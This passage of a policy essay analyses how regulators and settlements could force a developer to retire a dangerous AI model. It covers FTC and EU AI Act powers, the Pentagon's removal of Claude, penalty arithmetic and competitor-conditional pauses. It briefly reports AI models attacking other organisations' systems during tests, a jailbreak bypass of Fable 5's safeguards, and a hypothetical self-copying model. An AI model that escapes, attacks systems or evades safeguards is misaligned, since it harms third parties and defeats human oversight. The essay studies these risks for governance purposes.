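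To confirm a deletion, someone at the company signed a statement under penalty of perjury, but no inspector had to examine the company's drives. The threat of prosecution gave the signer a reason to be honest but did not show that they had found every copy. The FTC was stricter about Rite Aid's data security, which an FTC-approved outside assessor must review every two years without relying mainly on what managers say. In principle, the FTC could require the same kind of review for the deletion of a model.

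The Cambridge Analytica, Everalbum and Rite Aid orders each last twenty years, or longer if the government sues over a breach. Everalbum had to report on its compliance after a year and create certain records for ten years. FTC staff may interview Everalbum employees who agree to it and may pose as customers. Rite Aid's chief executive or another senior officer must certify compliance every year.

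These orders also bind whoever takes over the company, which matters if a developer with a retired model is sold or goes bankrupt. Rite Aid was in bankruptcy when it settled, and the bankruptcy court made the settlement binding on any trustee. But long supervision does not guarantee that a company will comply. Rite Aid had been under an earlier FTC order since 2010, and in 2023 the FTC accused it of breaking that order.

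### Why these were easier cases

Most of the companies lost little by deleting their models. Cambridge Analytica no longer had a business, and Rite Aid had stopped using face recognition in 2020. According to JD Supra, there was no indication of whether WW had built any algorithms from the children's data. Everalbum had more to lose, since it had renamed itself Paravision and sold face recognition to other businesses. But according to LexBlog, a larger company could probably absorb the loss of a model or two and rebuild them within days or weeks. The developer in the hypothetical case would lose its main product, and rebuilding it could take months and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

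The customers were also on the FTC's side, since the companies had misused their data. Most customers of a dangerous general-purpose model would want to keep it, and a hospital that relied on it might ask a court to delay the order. The model's weights would be stored in many more places than a pharmacy chain's face recognition software.

In most of these cases the FTC also had less to prove. Against Cambridge Analytica, Everalbum and WW, it had to show where the data came from and what the company had told people, which it could do with emails and records. It did not have to show that the algorithms were dangerous. The developer in the invented case may have trained its model lawfully, in which case the FTC could not argue that the model was the proceeds of wrongdoing.

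The FTC could argue instead that selling the model was an unfair practice, as it argued about Rite Aid's use of face recognition. Under American law, a practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The testers' finding would be strong evidence of likely injury, but the developer would reply that only a criminal could cause the injury and that millions of people benefit from the model. The outcome is hard to predict, and the Rite Aid case offers little guidance because the company settled and the FTC alleged harm that had already happened.

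If the FTC got an order, fines alone would not make this developer comply. Even if each day of disobedience counted as a separate violation, the company would earn back the daily penalty in about fifteen minutes. A judge can also order the company to comply and hold it in contempt if it refuses, and that threat would matter much more.

### What the European Commission can order

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to address risks of large-scale harm, including biological and chemical incidents. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission's strongest power is in *Article 93*, which lets it ask a developer to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model"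 where necessary and appropriate.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, meaning finished products, and the terms presumably mean much the same for models. Withdrawal keeps a product from reaching new customers, while recall also takes it out of service for existing ones. The developer in the invented case would face a recall because the danger comes from people who already use the model. Article 93 concerns the market and does not mention deletion, so a developer could probably comply while keeping the weights and perhaps using them internally.

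The AI Office would normally take several steps before it went this far. It would start with informal talks about compliance, which the European Commission calls "a first tool of choice". It can then demand documents under Article 91. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, for instance by testing it through the developer's API. Before the Commission requests a measure, the AI Office may also open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. According to the official explanation of the Act reproduced in Springlex (2024), developers have the same procedural rights as companies under EU product law, including at least ten working days to respond, except in urgent cases.

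Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a model's risks if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. The clause on withdrawal and recall does not include that condition. The Commission might therefore be able to request a recall without first evaluating the model, though a developer would surely challenge a request based on weak evidence.

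A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer in the invented case, the maximum would be about $55 million. If a fifth of its revenue comes from the EU, it would earn that back in 55 days of EU sales. The Commission could presumably fine it again, but one fine would not make a long delay unprofitable.

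### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety, including outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* adds that the office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, who could report a developer that secretly kept a withdrawn model running.

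In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models attacked other organisations' systems during tests. Virkkunen said a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU, and what had changed since.

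Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said it had so far sent only requests for information. The Act has exemptions for research, so the companies may argue that it doesn't cover incidents during internal testing.

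Some campaigners want the Commission to go faster. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell urge the EU's national leaders to make sure the Commission can follow its information requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. They also complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The AI Office may not have enough staff to check those declarations. Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030 and judged the planned numbers inadequate, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

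### Powers and bills elsewhere

Privacy regulators have sometimes acted faster. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority told OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country almost at once. The regulator then gave OpenAI until 30 April to make most of the changes it required, until 31 May to submit a plan for checking users' ages, and until 30 September to put the plan into effect. ChatGPT was back by the end of April. Italy could set later dates for the remaining work because OpenAI had already switched the service off. The nuclear ban treaty similarly requires states to take their weapons out of operation before they start dismantling them.

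China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators suspend a service that breaks them if the company refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious. The rules cover services offered to the public in China, so they may not apply to a model that a company uses only internally.

Britain and Australia have both used privacy law against Clearview AI, an American company that built a face recognition database from billions of online photographs. Australia's regulator told the company in November 2021 to destroy Australians' images within 90 days. In August 2024 the regulator said it would take no further action, although it was unclear whether Clearview had complied. Britain's regulator fined the company £7.5 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. A tribunal ruled against the regulator in 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign police forces, but a higher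 tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025. A developer with many British or Australian customers would have more reason to obey than Clearview, a foreign company with little to lose by ignoring either regulator.

In the United States, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that the bill proposes penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, a twentieth of what the invented developer earns daily. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would bar companies from deploying an advanced model unless they take part in federal testing, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. Both bills lapse on 3 January 2027 unless the present Congress passes them.

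In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down promptly but set no date for doing so. The governor vetoed it, and SB 53, which California passed a year later, contains no shutdown requirement.

### How a settlement could make a timetable binding

Suppose the FTC investigates the developer in the invented case, and the developer offers to end public access by day 90 and delete the weights by day 100. The developer can change those dates later if it only publishes them, but it needs the FTC's approval to change them if they are in a settlement.

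In the Everalbum case, FTC staff investigated and drafted a complaint. The company then signed a settlement agreement giving up its right to challenge the order in court, without admitting wrongdoing. The FTC published such agreements for 30 days of public comment, after which it could withdraw from the agreement or make the order final. Once final, the order had the same force as one won in a contested case, and the company could face penalties for each violation.

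Such a bargain would let the developer avoid a trial and have some say over the pace, while the FTC would get a deadline without having to prove in court that the model is dangerous. A consent order would also supply most of what a transition commitment needs. The developer could keep running the model under agreed limits until the deadline, but would need an outsider's permission for an extension. This resembles the nuclear ban treaty's procedure, in which an armed state negotiates its own destruction plan and the other members then approve it. No other existing arrangement comes as close, although every company in the FTC's cases had much less to give up.

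A developer could earn a lot between signing a settlement and the final order. Rite Aid's chief executive signed its settlement on 13 December 2023, and the judge approved it 72 days later. The delay was partly because a bankruptcy court had to agree first. The invented developer would earn $360 million in that time. Everalbum agreed to comply from the day it signed, but its 90 days for deletion began only when the FTC issued the order. A settlement over a dangerous model should therefore start both the interim limits and the countdown on the day it is signed.

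The EU has a similar route. If, during a structured dialogue, a developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The article refers to commitments to carry out "mitigation measures", which it lists separately from withdrawal, so a lawyer could argue that a retirement date does not count, though taking a model out of use is plainly one way to reduce its risk. The Act also does not appear to list breaking a commitment as grounds for a fine, so the Commission might have to request a withdrawal first and then fine the developer for refusing.

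European competition law has used binding commitments for longer. In 2009 Microsoft promised to offer Windows users a choice of web browsers for five years, and the European Commission made the promise binding. A version of Windows left out the choice screen for more than a year in 2011 and 2012, while the Commission relied on Microsoft's own reports of its compliance. The Commission imposed a substantial fine of €561 million in 2013, but millions of users had already gone without the screen. A fine imposed after a similar delay would do little good if someone had already used a dangerous AI model to build a biological weapon.

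A settlement also depends on what the regulator can threaten. A developer that expects to win in court will refuse to sign or hold out for a later date. The regulator may accept weak terms to close a difficult case, and under Article 93 a weak commitment could end the Commission's action. Publishing the draft terms for comment, as the FTC does, lets outsiders object before that happens.

### Where government orders fall short

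An EU order would remove the model from the European market, but the developer could keep selling it in America and Asia. People in Europe might reach it by disguising their location, and a weapon built elsewhere could still kill people in Europe. The country where the developer is based has much more power, because it can act against the company's managers and data centres. The FTC ordered Everalbum to delete its models, including any it used only abroad. Acting against American developers is also politically risky for the EU. Bloomberg notes that the planned proceedings could raise tensions with President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

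If the developer has published the weights, an order against the developer would not affect the copies that strangers already have. Rite Aid was required to contact everyone who had received its models, which was possible only if it could find out who they were.

Proving danger is a more common problem, since tests often leave experts unsure. For more than nine months, Anthropic had no compelling evidence either way about biological risk from its models. A "serious and substantiated concern" requires less than proof, but nobody knows whether a European court would consider results like Anthropic's enough to justify a recall.

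The Rite Aid order takes another approach by putting the burden of proof on the company. After its five-year ban on face recognition ends, Rite Aid may use such a system only while it has sound scientific evidence that the results are likely to be accurate. The FTC does not need to prove that the system is inaccurate. A settlement over an AI model could likewise require withdrawal on day 90 unless the developer shows that its safeguards work. Developers would resist such a term because it could force them to withdraw a model that is in fact safe, which is the same reason Anthropic abandoned its old thresholds.

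A government may also want to keep the model for itself. If a government agency asks for material covered by the orders against Everalbum and Cambridge Analytica, the companies may keep it instead of deleting it. This exception is sensible when investigators need evidence, but if an order against a general-purpose model used the same wording, a request from the Defense Department might be enough to save the weights. The EU's Act does not apply to AI systems used only for military or national security purposes. When Trump told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's models, he gave the Defense Department six months to replace them, twice as long as the invented developer's customers would get.

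## What must a retirement timetable contain?

A retirement timetable needs limits that start on the first day, deadlines the developer can't change on its own, and a penalty larger than the profit from missing them. It must also specify who decides that the model is dangerous, which copies exist, who may have extra time, and when the developer may bring the model back. Each clause has a loose version that sounds reasonable but would let the developer in the invented case keep earning $5 million a day.

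Two events in 2026 tested parts of such a timetable. On 12 June the US government told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

The Pentagon took much longer to remove Claude from its systems. After a dispute over military uses, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February that the department would stop using it within six months. The department was still using Claude weeks after the announcement, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Both cases show how customers and officials behave when a model must be removed, though neither involved a developer keeping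 its own promise.

### Starting the clock

A loose trigger might begin retirement if the developer determines that the model poses an unacceptable risk. The developer can then avoid retiring the model by not making that determination. Under its 2025 scaling policy, Anthropic would resolve unintentionally ambiguous wording by following the judgment of its chief executive or the officer in charge of the policy.

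A government can also act on too little evidence. The US government's June letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later tested the reported way around Fable 5's safeguards and found that several weaker models, including two from other developers, could identify the same software flaws. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but it named the models, so others could check it.

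Anthropic then proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A retirement trigger should also depend on how much the model adds to what people can already do, but the baseline has to stay fixed. If the baseline includes every other model on sale, the developer can argue that its own model adds nothing once a rival sells an equally dangerous one. Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment describes a better comparison, in which one group of novices has search engines, textbooks and the model, and another has only the search engines and textbooks.

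The full experiment would involve building a weapon, so testers would use laboratory tasks with a harmless pathogen. Because even these take months, the timetable should have two triggers. A worrying result on a quick test would start the interim limits, and a finding from the slower tests would start the retirement schedule. The interim limits stay in place while the evidence is ambiguous, as Anthropic's was for more than nine months. The limits cost the developer money every day, which gives it a reason to finish the tests.

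Three outside experts, named before the model's release, could decide whether testers have made the finding. They would have seven days, and if they missed that deadline the trigger would count as met.

### Listing the copies and the users

A clause such as "The developer will declare all copies of the model within 30 days" might cover only the finished model, and it leaves 30 days in which someone could make an unrecorded copy. A stricter clause would require the developer to keep a register of copies from the first day of training, include every version derived from the model, and give the register to an auditor within 48 hours of the event that triggers the commitment.

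The developer also needs a list of uses, which can be harder to compile. In July the Air Force Research Laboratory gave contractors about three weeks to find and report all their uses of Anthropic's products, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). Software companies build on one another's products, so a contractor may not know that an application relies on Claude. The developer can see which accounts query its model, but not which hospitals use the model through a reseller. Its contracts should require resellers to keep a list of those customers.

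### Limits that apply at once

If the clause requires only *reasonable interim measures*, the developer will choose mild ones. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the company would pick the measure that changed least for customers among those that met its safety standard. That is sensible if someone else decides what meets the standard, but a developer that decides for itself can settle on the measure it finds least burdensome.

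The timetable should specify in advance what limits the developer will impose. In the invented case, on day 0 the developer would send everyone's advanced biology questions to a weaker model and move all users whose identity it had not checked to that model. The same day, it would stop all new sales, copying and further training, start logging what people ask, and search older logs for anyone who had already received dangerous help.

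Developers have done most of these things already. Fable 5 passes blocked questions to an older model, and Anthropic keeps its customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, though it admits that this has lost it goodwill. Google gave its strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon, a limited release instead of a public one, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

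A developer should build its biology filter before release and pay outsiders to attack it. A developer that started building only on day 0, when the trigger occurs, would have no reliable filter to switch on. In June, Anthropic and the government spent more than two weeks examining and fixing one reported bypass. If the outsiders can still get through the filter on day 0, every customer should lose access within 24 hours.

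### Dates, exemptions and extensions

The timetable should fix calendar dates as soon as the panel confirms the finding, and only the panel should be able to change them. If the wording is *the developer will end public access within 180 days of its notice*, the developer can postpone the deadline by issuing another notice. The Pentagon postponed a deadline in a similar way. Hegseth's announcement implied a deadline of 27 August. A memo of 6 March allowed 180 days, which moved it to 2 September, and an almost identical memo of 2 April allowed 180 days from its own date, which moved it to 29 September. A 33-day delay like this would be worth $165 million to the invented developer.

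Late notice can also use up time at the start. The Air Force issued its own order on 21 May. Its research laboratory sent contractors the July notice 98 days into the 180-day period, though it had apparently told some of them earlier. The laboratory asked them to finish four weeks before the department's deadline, to leave room for problems. The invented developer should notify every customer on day 0 and plan to finish each stage early.

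A single final date encourages customers to wait. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported in March that some military users were stalling, and that others were preparing to go back to Claude because they expected the dispute to end. If some customers lose access on day 30 and more on day 60, the rest have good reason to believe they will lose it on day 90.

A Pentagon unit could request an exemption only if its work was critical to national security operations and it had no viable alternative, and it had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. Only the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, could approve the request, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reported that the memo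 restricted exemptions to "rare and extraordinary circumstances". Even so, the contracts lawyer Franklin Turner expected "a flurry of waiver requests", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump's Pentagon* (2026).

A looser test, such as *serious disruption*, would admit almost every large customer, much as a similar phrase did for methyl bromide. In the invented case, an exemption should specify one service, one task and an end date. The panel would grant it for 30 days and could renew it once. The biology block would stay on throughout. The customer would pay only the cost of running the model, so the developer would not profit from requesting more exemptions.

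Some customers will need longer than that. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, told Military Times that certifying a replacement system for the military could take 12 to 18 months. A model that helps people build weapons can't stay in service that long. Any hospital or ministry that builds on a leading model should therefore keep a tested fallback from the start, and the developer can require this in its contracts.

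Extensions for the developer itself should be even rarer. A fire at the data centre that holds the backups might justify another week to delete them, but not another week of sales.

### Reports, disputes and a way back

A timetable that says only "the developer will report regularly on its progress" lets the developer choose flattering figures. It could announce that 95 percent of users had moved off the model while the other 5 percent sent most of the questions. A useful weekly report would give the number of questions answered, the accounts still connected, the machines that hold the weights, and any jailbreaks found. An auditor with direct access to the logs would check the report. The Pentagon, by contrast, relied on contractors to report their own use through an online form.

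Lawsuits could also stop the timetable. On 27 August a judge in California sided with Anthropic against the government's broader restrictions, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. A developer that expected months of such rulings would sue on day 1 if suing stopped the timetable. It should agree in advance that the limits and access dates continue during any dispute. But deletion can't be undone, so the developer could store one encrypted copy until the case ends.

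If the model can be made safe, the developer will want to keep it. A loose clause that let it *restore access once adequate safeguards are in place* would allow the developer to declare its own safeguards adequate on day 89. Karnofsky suggests having an outside team certify safeguards only after trying and failing to get dangerous help from the model. In the invented case, the developer could apply for certification once, by day 45, but the retirement dates would still apply while the team worked, and the developer could no longer restore access once the model was deleted.

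Fable 5 shows how a restriction can end quickly. Anthropic's new filter blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it. More than 100 trusted companies and institutions regained access to Mythos 5 first, according to Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's powerful AI models*, and the public regained access to Fable 5 a few days later. The filter also led to more refusals of harmless coding questions.

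Blocking 99 percent of attempts would not be enough for biological weapons. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, someone who makes 300 attempts has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The developer might notice and block that person first, and Anthropic reported that the few answers that got through were not detailed enough to help an attacker. The outside team would have to test whether both the early blocking and the lack of detail hold for biology.

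### The invented case, day by day

Suppose $2 million of the developer's $5 million a day comes from people whose identity it has not checked, and $3 million from organisations it knows. The testers report the danger on day 0.

| Day | What the developer does | Who can still use the model | Daily revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Applies the limits, notifies every customer and stops using the model for AI research | Checked organisations, without advanced biology; staff doing other work | $3 million |
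| 2 | Gives the auditor the register of copies | The same | $3 million |
| 7 | Publishes fixed dates once the panel confirms the finding | The same | $3 million |
| 14 | Ends all other internal use | Checked organisations; a few safety testers | $3 million |
| 30 | Cuts off customers with a ready replacement | Organisations with an approved plan for moving | $1.5 million |
| 60 | Cuts off all but essential services | Hospitals and similar services | $0.5 million |
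| 90 | Ends general access and wipes every copy outside one secure site | Holders of exemptions | Running costs only |
| 150 | Ends the last exemption | Nobody | None |
| 160 | Destroys the last copy and its keys in front of the auditor | Nobody | None |

If nobody needs an exemption, the developer can destroy the last copy on day 100. Either way, it earns $150 million from the model in the first 90 days, instead of the $450 million it would have earned by keeping the full service running. It would recover part of the difference from customers who pay for the weaker model.

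Customer contracts have to allow for the timetable's steps before the trigger occurs. Each contract should let the developer withdraw the model at any stage, require it to refund the unused part of any advance payment, and let the customer leave without a fee. A customer that paid $120,000 for a year and lost the model after five months would get $70,000 back. The developer could not sign or renew any contract that ran past the customer's cut-off date.

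Customers would need practical help too. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned after the June suspension that companies may have built a model into internal tools, autonomous agents and other systems that send it data automatically. If the model stopped responding, some of these would fail. The developer should offer the weaker model through the same connection and warn customers which tasks it does badly.

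Internal use needs its own deadline, because a developer that promised only to withdraw the model from the market could still use it to build an equally dangerous successor. Barnett warns that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress through inference alone, without another large training run. The developer has little excuse for delay, since its engineers can switch to another model in days and essential services such as hospitals don't depend on its internal use. A few named testers could keep access on an isolated network to study the danger and check the filter.

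### When breaking the promise pays

Suppose the developer can earn an amount *G* by running the model past its deadline before anyone finds out. Someone detects the breach with probability *q*, and if so, a court or regulator imposes a penalty *F* with probability *e*. The expected penalty is *q* × *e* × *F*, so a developer that cares only about profit will comply only if:

*q* × *e* × *F* ≥ *G*

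If the developer runs the full service for 180 extra days, *G* is $900 million. If *q* is 0.6 and *e* is 0.5, the developer has a 30 percent chance of paying, so *F* must be at least $3 billion, or 600 days of revenue.

No penalty in the laws described earlier is nearly large enough to deter the developer. Even if courts counted each of the 180 days as a separate violation, California and New York could together impose at most $718 million. Adding an EU fine of about $55 million would bring the total to about a quarter of the amount needed.

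The inequality leaves out some costs. Strictly, *G* should be profit, which is less than revenue. The developer would also risk ruinous lawsuits and damage to its reputation if someone used the model in an attack. But managers who think an attack is unlikely will not give those lawsuits much weight.

Raising *F* is only one way to make the promise hold.

| Situation | *G* | *q* | *e* | *F* needed |
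|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full service runs 180 days late | $900 million | 0.6 | 0.5 | $3 billion |
| The same, after customers come to depend on the model | $1.44 billion | 0.6 | 0.2 | $12 billion |
| Only essential services run 180 days late | $90 million | 0.6 | 0.5 | $300 million |
| An auditor catches the full service within a week, and a bond pays out | $35 million | 0.95 | 0.9 | $41 million |

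The calendar's early stages reduce the developer's temptation to delay retirement as well as the danger. By day 89 the developer is earning $0.5 million a day, so it has much less to gain from keeping its last customers for another six months. It could still try to restore the full service, but thousands of returning customers would be hard to hide.

Frequent checks help even more. In the last row, the auditor stops the breach after the developer has earned $35 million, and the bond pays without a lawsuit. A deposit of $41 million would then be roughly enough, although it would have to be somewhat larger because the first check will occasionally miss a breach. Daily tests can easily detect public sales, but not a hidden copy in the company's own laboratory, for which *q* may be too low for any affordable penalty to be enough.

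The required penalty rises as customers come to depend on the model. In the second row, the developer has added customers until the model earns $8 million a day, so *G* rises by more than half. *e* falls to 0.2 because judges and ministers hesitate to punish a company for keeping hospitals running. Together, these changes quadruple the required penalty. The numbers are invented, but the Pentagon showed the same reluctance. It moved its own deadline after declaring Claude a security risk, while military users were relying on the model for intelligence work during a war with Iran. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, told the BBC that such tools are "not just plug and play".

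Barnett adds that AI companies will probably gain political and economic power as their products spread, and will use that power to lobby against restraint. That would lower *e* further. A developer should therefore put up its bond before release, when the model has no customers to argue for keeping it.

### Does a deadline excuse the danger?

Critics can object that a timetable turns a present danger into an approved activity. A developer that knowingly sells a model that can help with biological weapons would otherwise have to keep justifying those sales, but a timetable lets it reply that it is on schedule. Regulators may wait for a 90-day deadline to pass instead of acting, and a court may treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care. Developers might also release risky models more readily if they know they can keep selling them for months after a bad finding.

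The announcement is itself dangerous, because anyone who wants a biological weapon can learn from it that this model can help and that they have ninety days left to use it.

GPT-4o gives the objection some support, because OpenAI kept it in ChatGPT for six months after restoring it in August 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. Harrison Dupré describes a lawsuit by the family of Austin Gordon, who went back to GPT-4o after OpenAI restored it and later died by suicide. The family blames the model, but this is an allegation about one death. OpenAI had set no retirement date when it brought the model back. A fixed date in autumn 2025 might have shortened users' extra exposure to the model, but not restoring it would have avoided that exposure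 altogether.

An example with invented numbers shows what a timetable can and can't do. Suppose the unrestricted model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of enabling an attack that would kill 100,000 people, and that strict limits would cut that chance by 95 percent.

| What the developer does | Chance of an attack | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to sign and runs the model for two years | 7 percent | About 7,000 |
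| Runs the full service for ninety days | 0.9 percent | About 900 |
| Runs the model under strict limits for ninety days | 0.045 percent | About 45 |
| Stops at once | None from continued use | None from continued use |

The timetable with strict limits is far better than a developer's refusal to stop, and twenty times better than a ninety-day deadline without limits. But it is worse than stopping at once, unless a sudden stop would kill more than about 45 people, for example through failures in hospitals. So the objection succeeds whenever someone has the power to stop the model immediately and customers can cope. The events of June show that a government sometimes has that power, although in that case Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and customers could go back to Anthropic's older models.

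A timetable is justified mainly when nobody can force an immediate stop, or when particular services need time to move safely. Even then, the promise should state that compliance is no defence in a lawsuit and that a regulator may order an earlier stop. The developer should end all access within a day if the weights are stolen, a serious jailbreak occurs or there is evidence of an attempted attack. It should switch on the limits before it announces the finding, and the announcement should leave out details of what the model can do.

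### When there should be no transition

A transition period makes sense when each misuse does limited harm and people have time to notice and respond, as with most fraud. If a model finds software flaws, giving access only to the companies that fix them may even reduce the danger.

If a model could help someone make biological weapons, a period of continued use is defensible only if outside testers have already tried and failed to get past its filters, because nobody can recall a pathogen after its release. If the filters in the invented case fail on day 0, the developer should end general access immediately, and hospitals should switch to their fallbacks. The later dates would then apply only to disposing of the model's weights.

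The same applies to a model that can copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help. Filters on customers' questions would not contain it, because running it at all is dangerous. Barnett cites a report from the research organisation RAND on extreme ways to stop such a system, including electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet, and warns that even these might fail. The developer should stop every copy on the day it discovers the ability.

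A model that can automate AI research could stay available to customers for some weeks if they can't use it for that purpose. Its developer should stop using it for internal research immediately, because the developer can use it to automate that work.

If a developer can't protect a dangerous model from theft, it can't safely keep the model online, however well it screens customers. It should take the weights offline within hours, and delete them if it can't secure the offline copy either.

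## Can the promise depend on what competitors do?

A developer could promise to retire a dangerous model only if its rivals retire theirs. This kind of competitor-conditional commitment would answer a common argument against stopping, which is that customers would simply move to a less careful company. Anthropic made a loose offer along these lines in mid-2026. It wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too, as Felstead (2026) reports in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

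The condition makes sense only if the rivals' models are dangerous as well. If the developer in the hypothetical case sells the only model that gives serious help with biological weapons, withdrawing it removes that help even if rivals withdraw nothing. Waiting for rivals would then protect only the developer's revenue. But if a rival sells an equally dangerous model, a would-be attacker can switch to it, and the developer's withdrawal achieves much less.

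### Two developers with equally dangerous models

Suppose two developers each earn $5 million a day from a dangerous model. If both retire their models, customers move to the companies' safer models and each company earns $4 million a day. If only one retires its model, most of its customers leave, so it earns $1 million while its rival earns $8 million. Suppose also that each dollar earned from a dangerous model exposes its seller to 60 cents in expected costs from lawsuits, fines and the public reaction to an attack. The table shows what each developer has left after these costs, in millions of dollars a day.

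| | B retires its model | B keeps selling |
|---|---|---|
| **A retires its model** | A: 4, B: 4 | A: 1, B: 3.2 |
| **A keeps selling** | A: 3.2, B: 1 | A: 2, B: 2 |

Each developer does best by copying the other. If B retires its model, A gets 4 by retiring too and only 3.2 by selling. If B keeps selling, A gets 2 by selling and only 1 by retiring. Both developers prefer that both retire, but they can get stuck selling because neither wants to be the only one to stop. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

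If A thinks B will retire with probability *p*, retiring is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A and selling is worth 3.2*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Retiring is therefore the better choice only if *p* is above 5/9, or about 56 percent.

*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma instead. In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer would keep selling even if it were certain that the other had stopped, so reassurance alone wouldn't get either to stop. Whether the two developers are in a prisoner's dilemma depends on how much of the danger they bear themselves.

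| Expected cost per dollar of revenue | What the developers want |
|---|---|
| Less than 20 cents | Both prefer to keep selling |
| 20 to 50 cents | Both would gain if both stopped, but each would rather sell while the other stops (prisoner's dilemma) |
| 50 to 80 cents | Each would stop if the other did (assurance game) |
| More than 80 cents | Each would stop alone |

Stricter liability could therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game without an agreement between the companies. It may be needed because a developer would bear only a small part of the harm from a biological attack, which could easily be less than 50 cents of each dollar of harm.

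A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute sorts AI races in a similar way, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* In its "Trust" case, both sides prefer to pause but fear betrayal. In "Subversion", the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. The evidence that real developers are in the "Trust" case comes mostly from statements by people who work for them. In July 2026 senior employees of several companies signed a statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to say this, since it gains if its rivals believe it and stop.

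### A contract that binds only when enough others sign

An assurance contract takes effect only after a set number of parties have signed it. Crowdfunding sites use the same rule when they charge donors only if a project reaches its target. For the two developers, such a contract removes the risk of going first. If A signs and B doesn't, A can keep selling and still gets 2. If both sign, both retire their models and get 4. A therefore no longer has to be 56 percent sure that B will join before it signs.

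In an assurance game, the contract is also partly self-enforcing, because each developer prefers to comply as long as it believes the other is complying. In a prisoner's dilemma, the contract also needs a penalty, because a developer gains by selling while the other complies. If the expected cost is 40 cents per dollar, a developer that resumes selling alone gets $4.8 million a day instead of $4 million, so the expected penalty must exceed $800,000 a day.

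A hidden breach, such as secret use of the model for internal research, can undo the contract in either game. With the payoffs in the table, A would start selling again once it thought there was more than a 44 percent chance that B was cheating. Honest developers therefore need a way to show each other that they have stopped. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies with access like an employee's, much as government supervisors work inside large banks, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and OpenAI followed. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that the companies have not given evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators with partial access could miss a secretly retained model.

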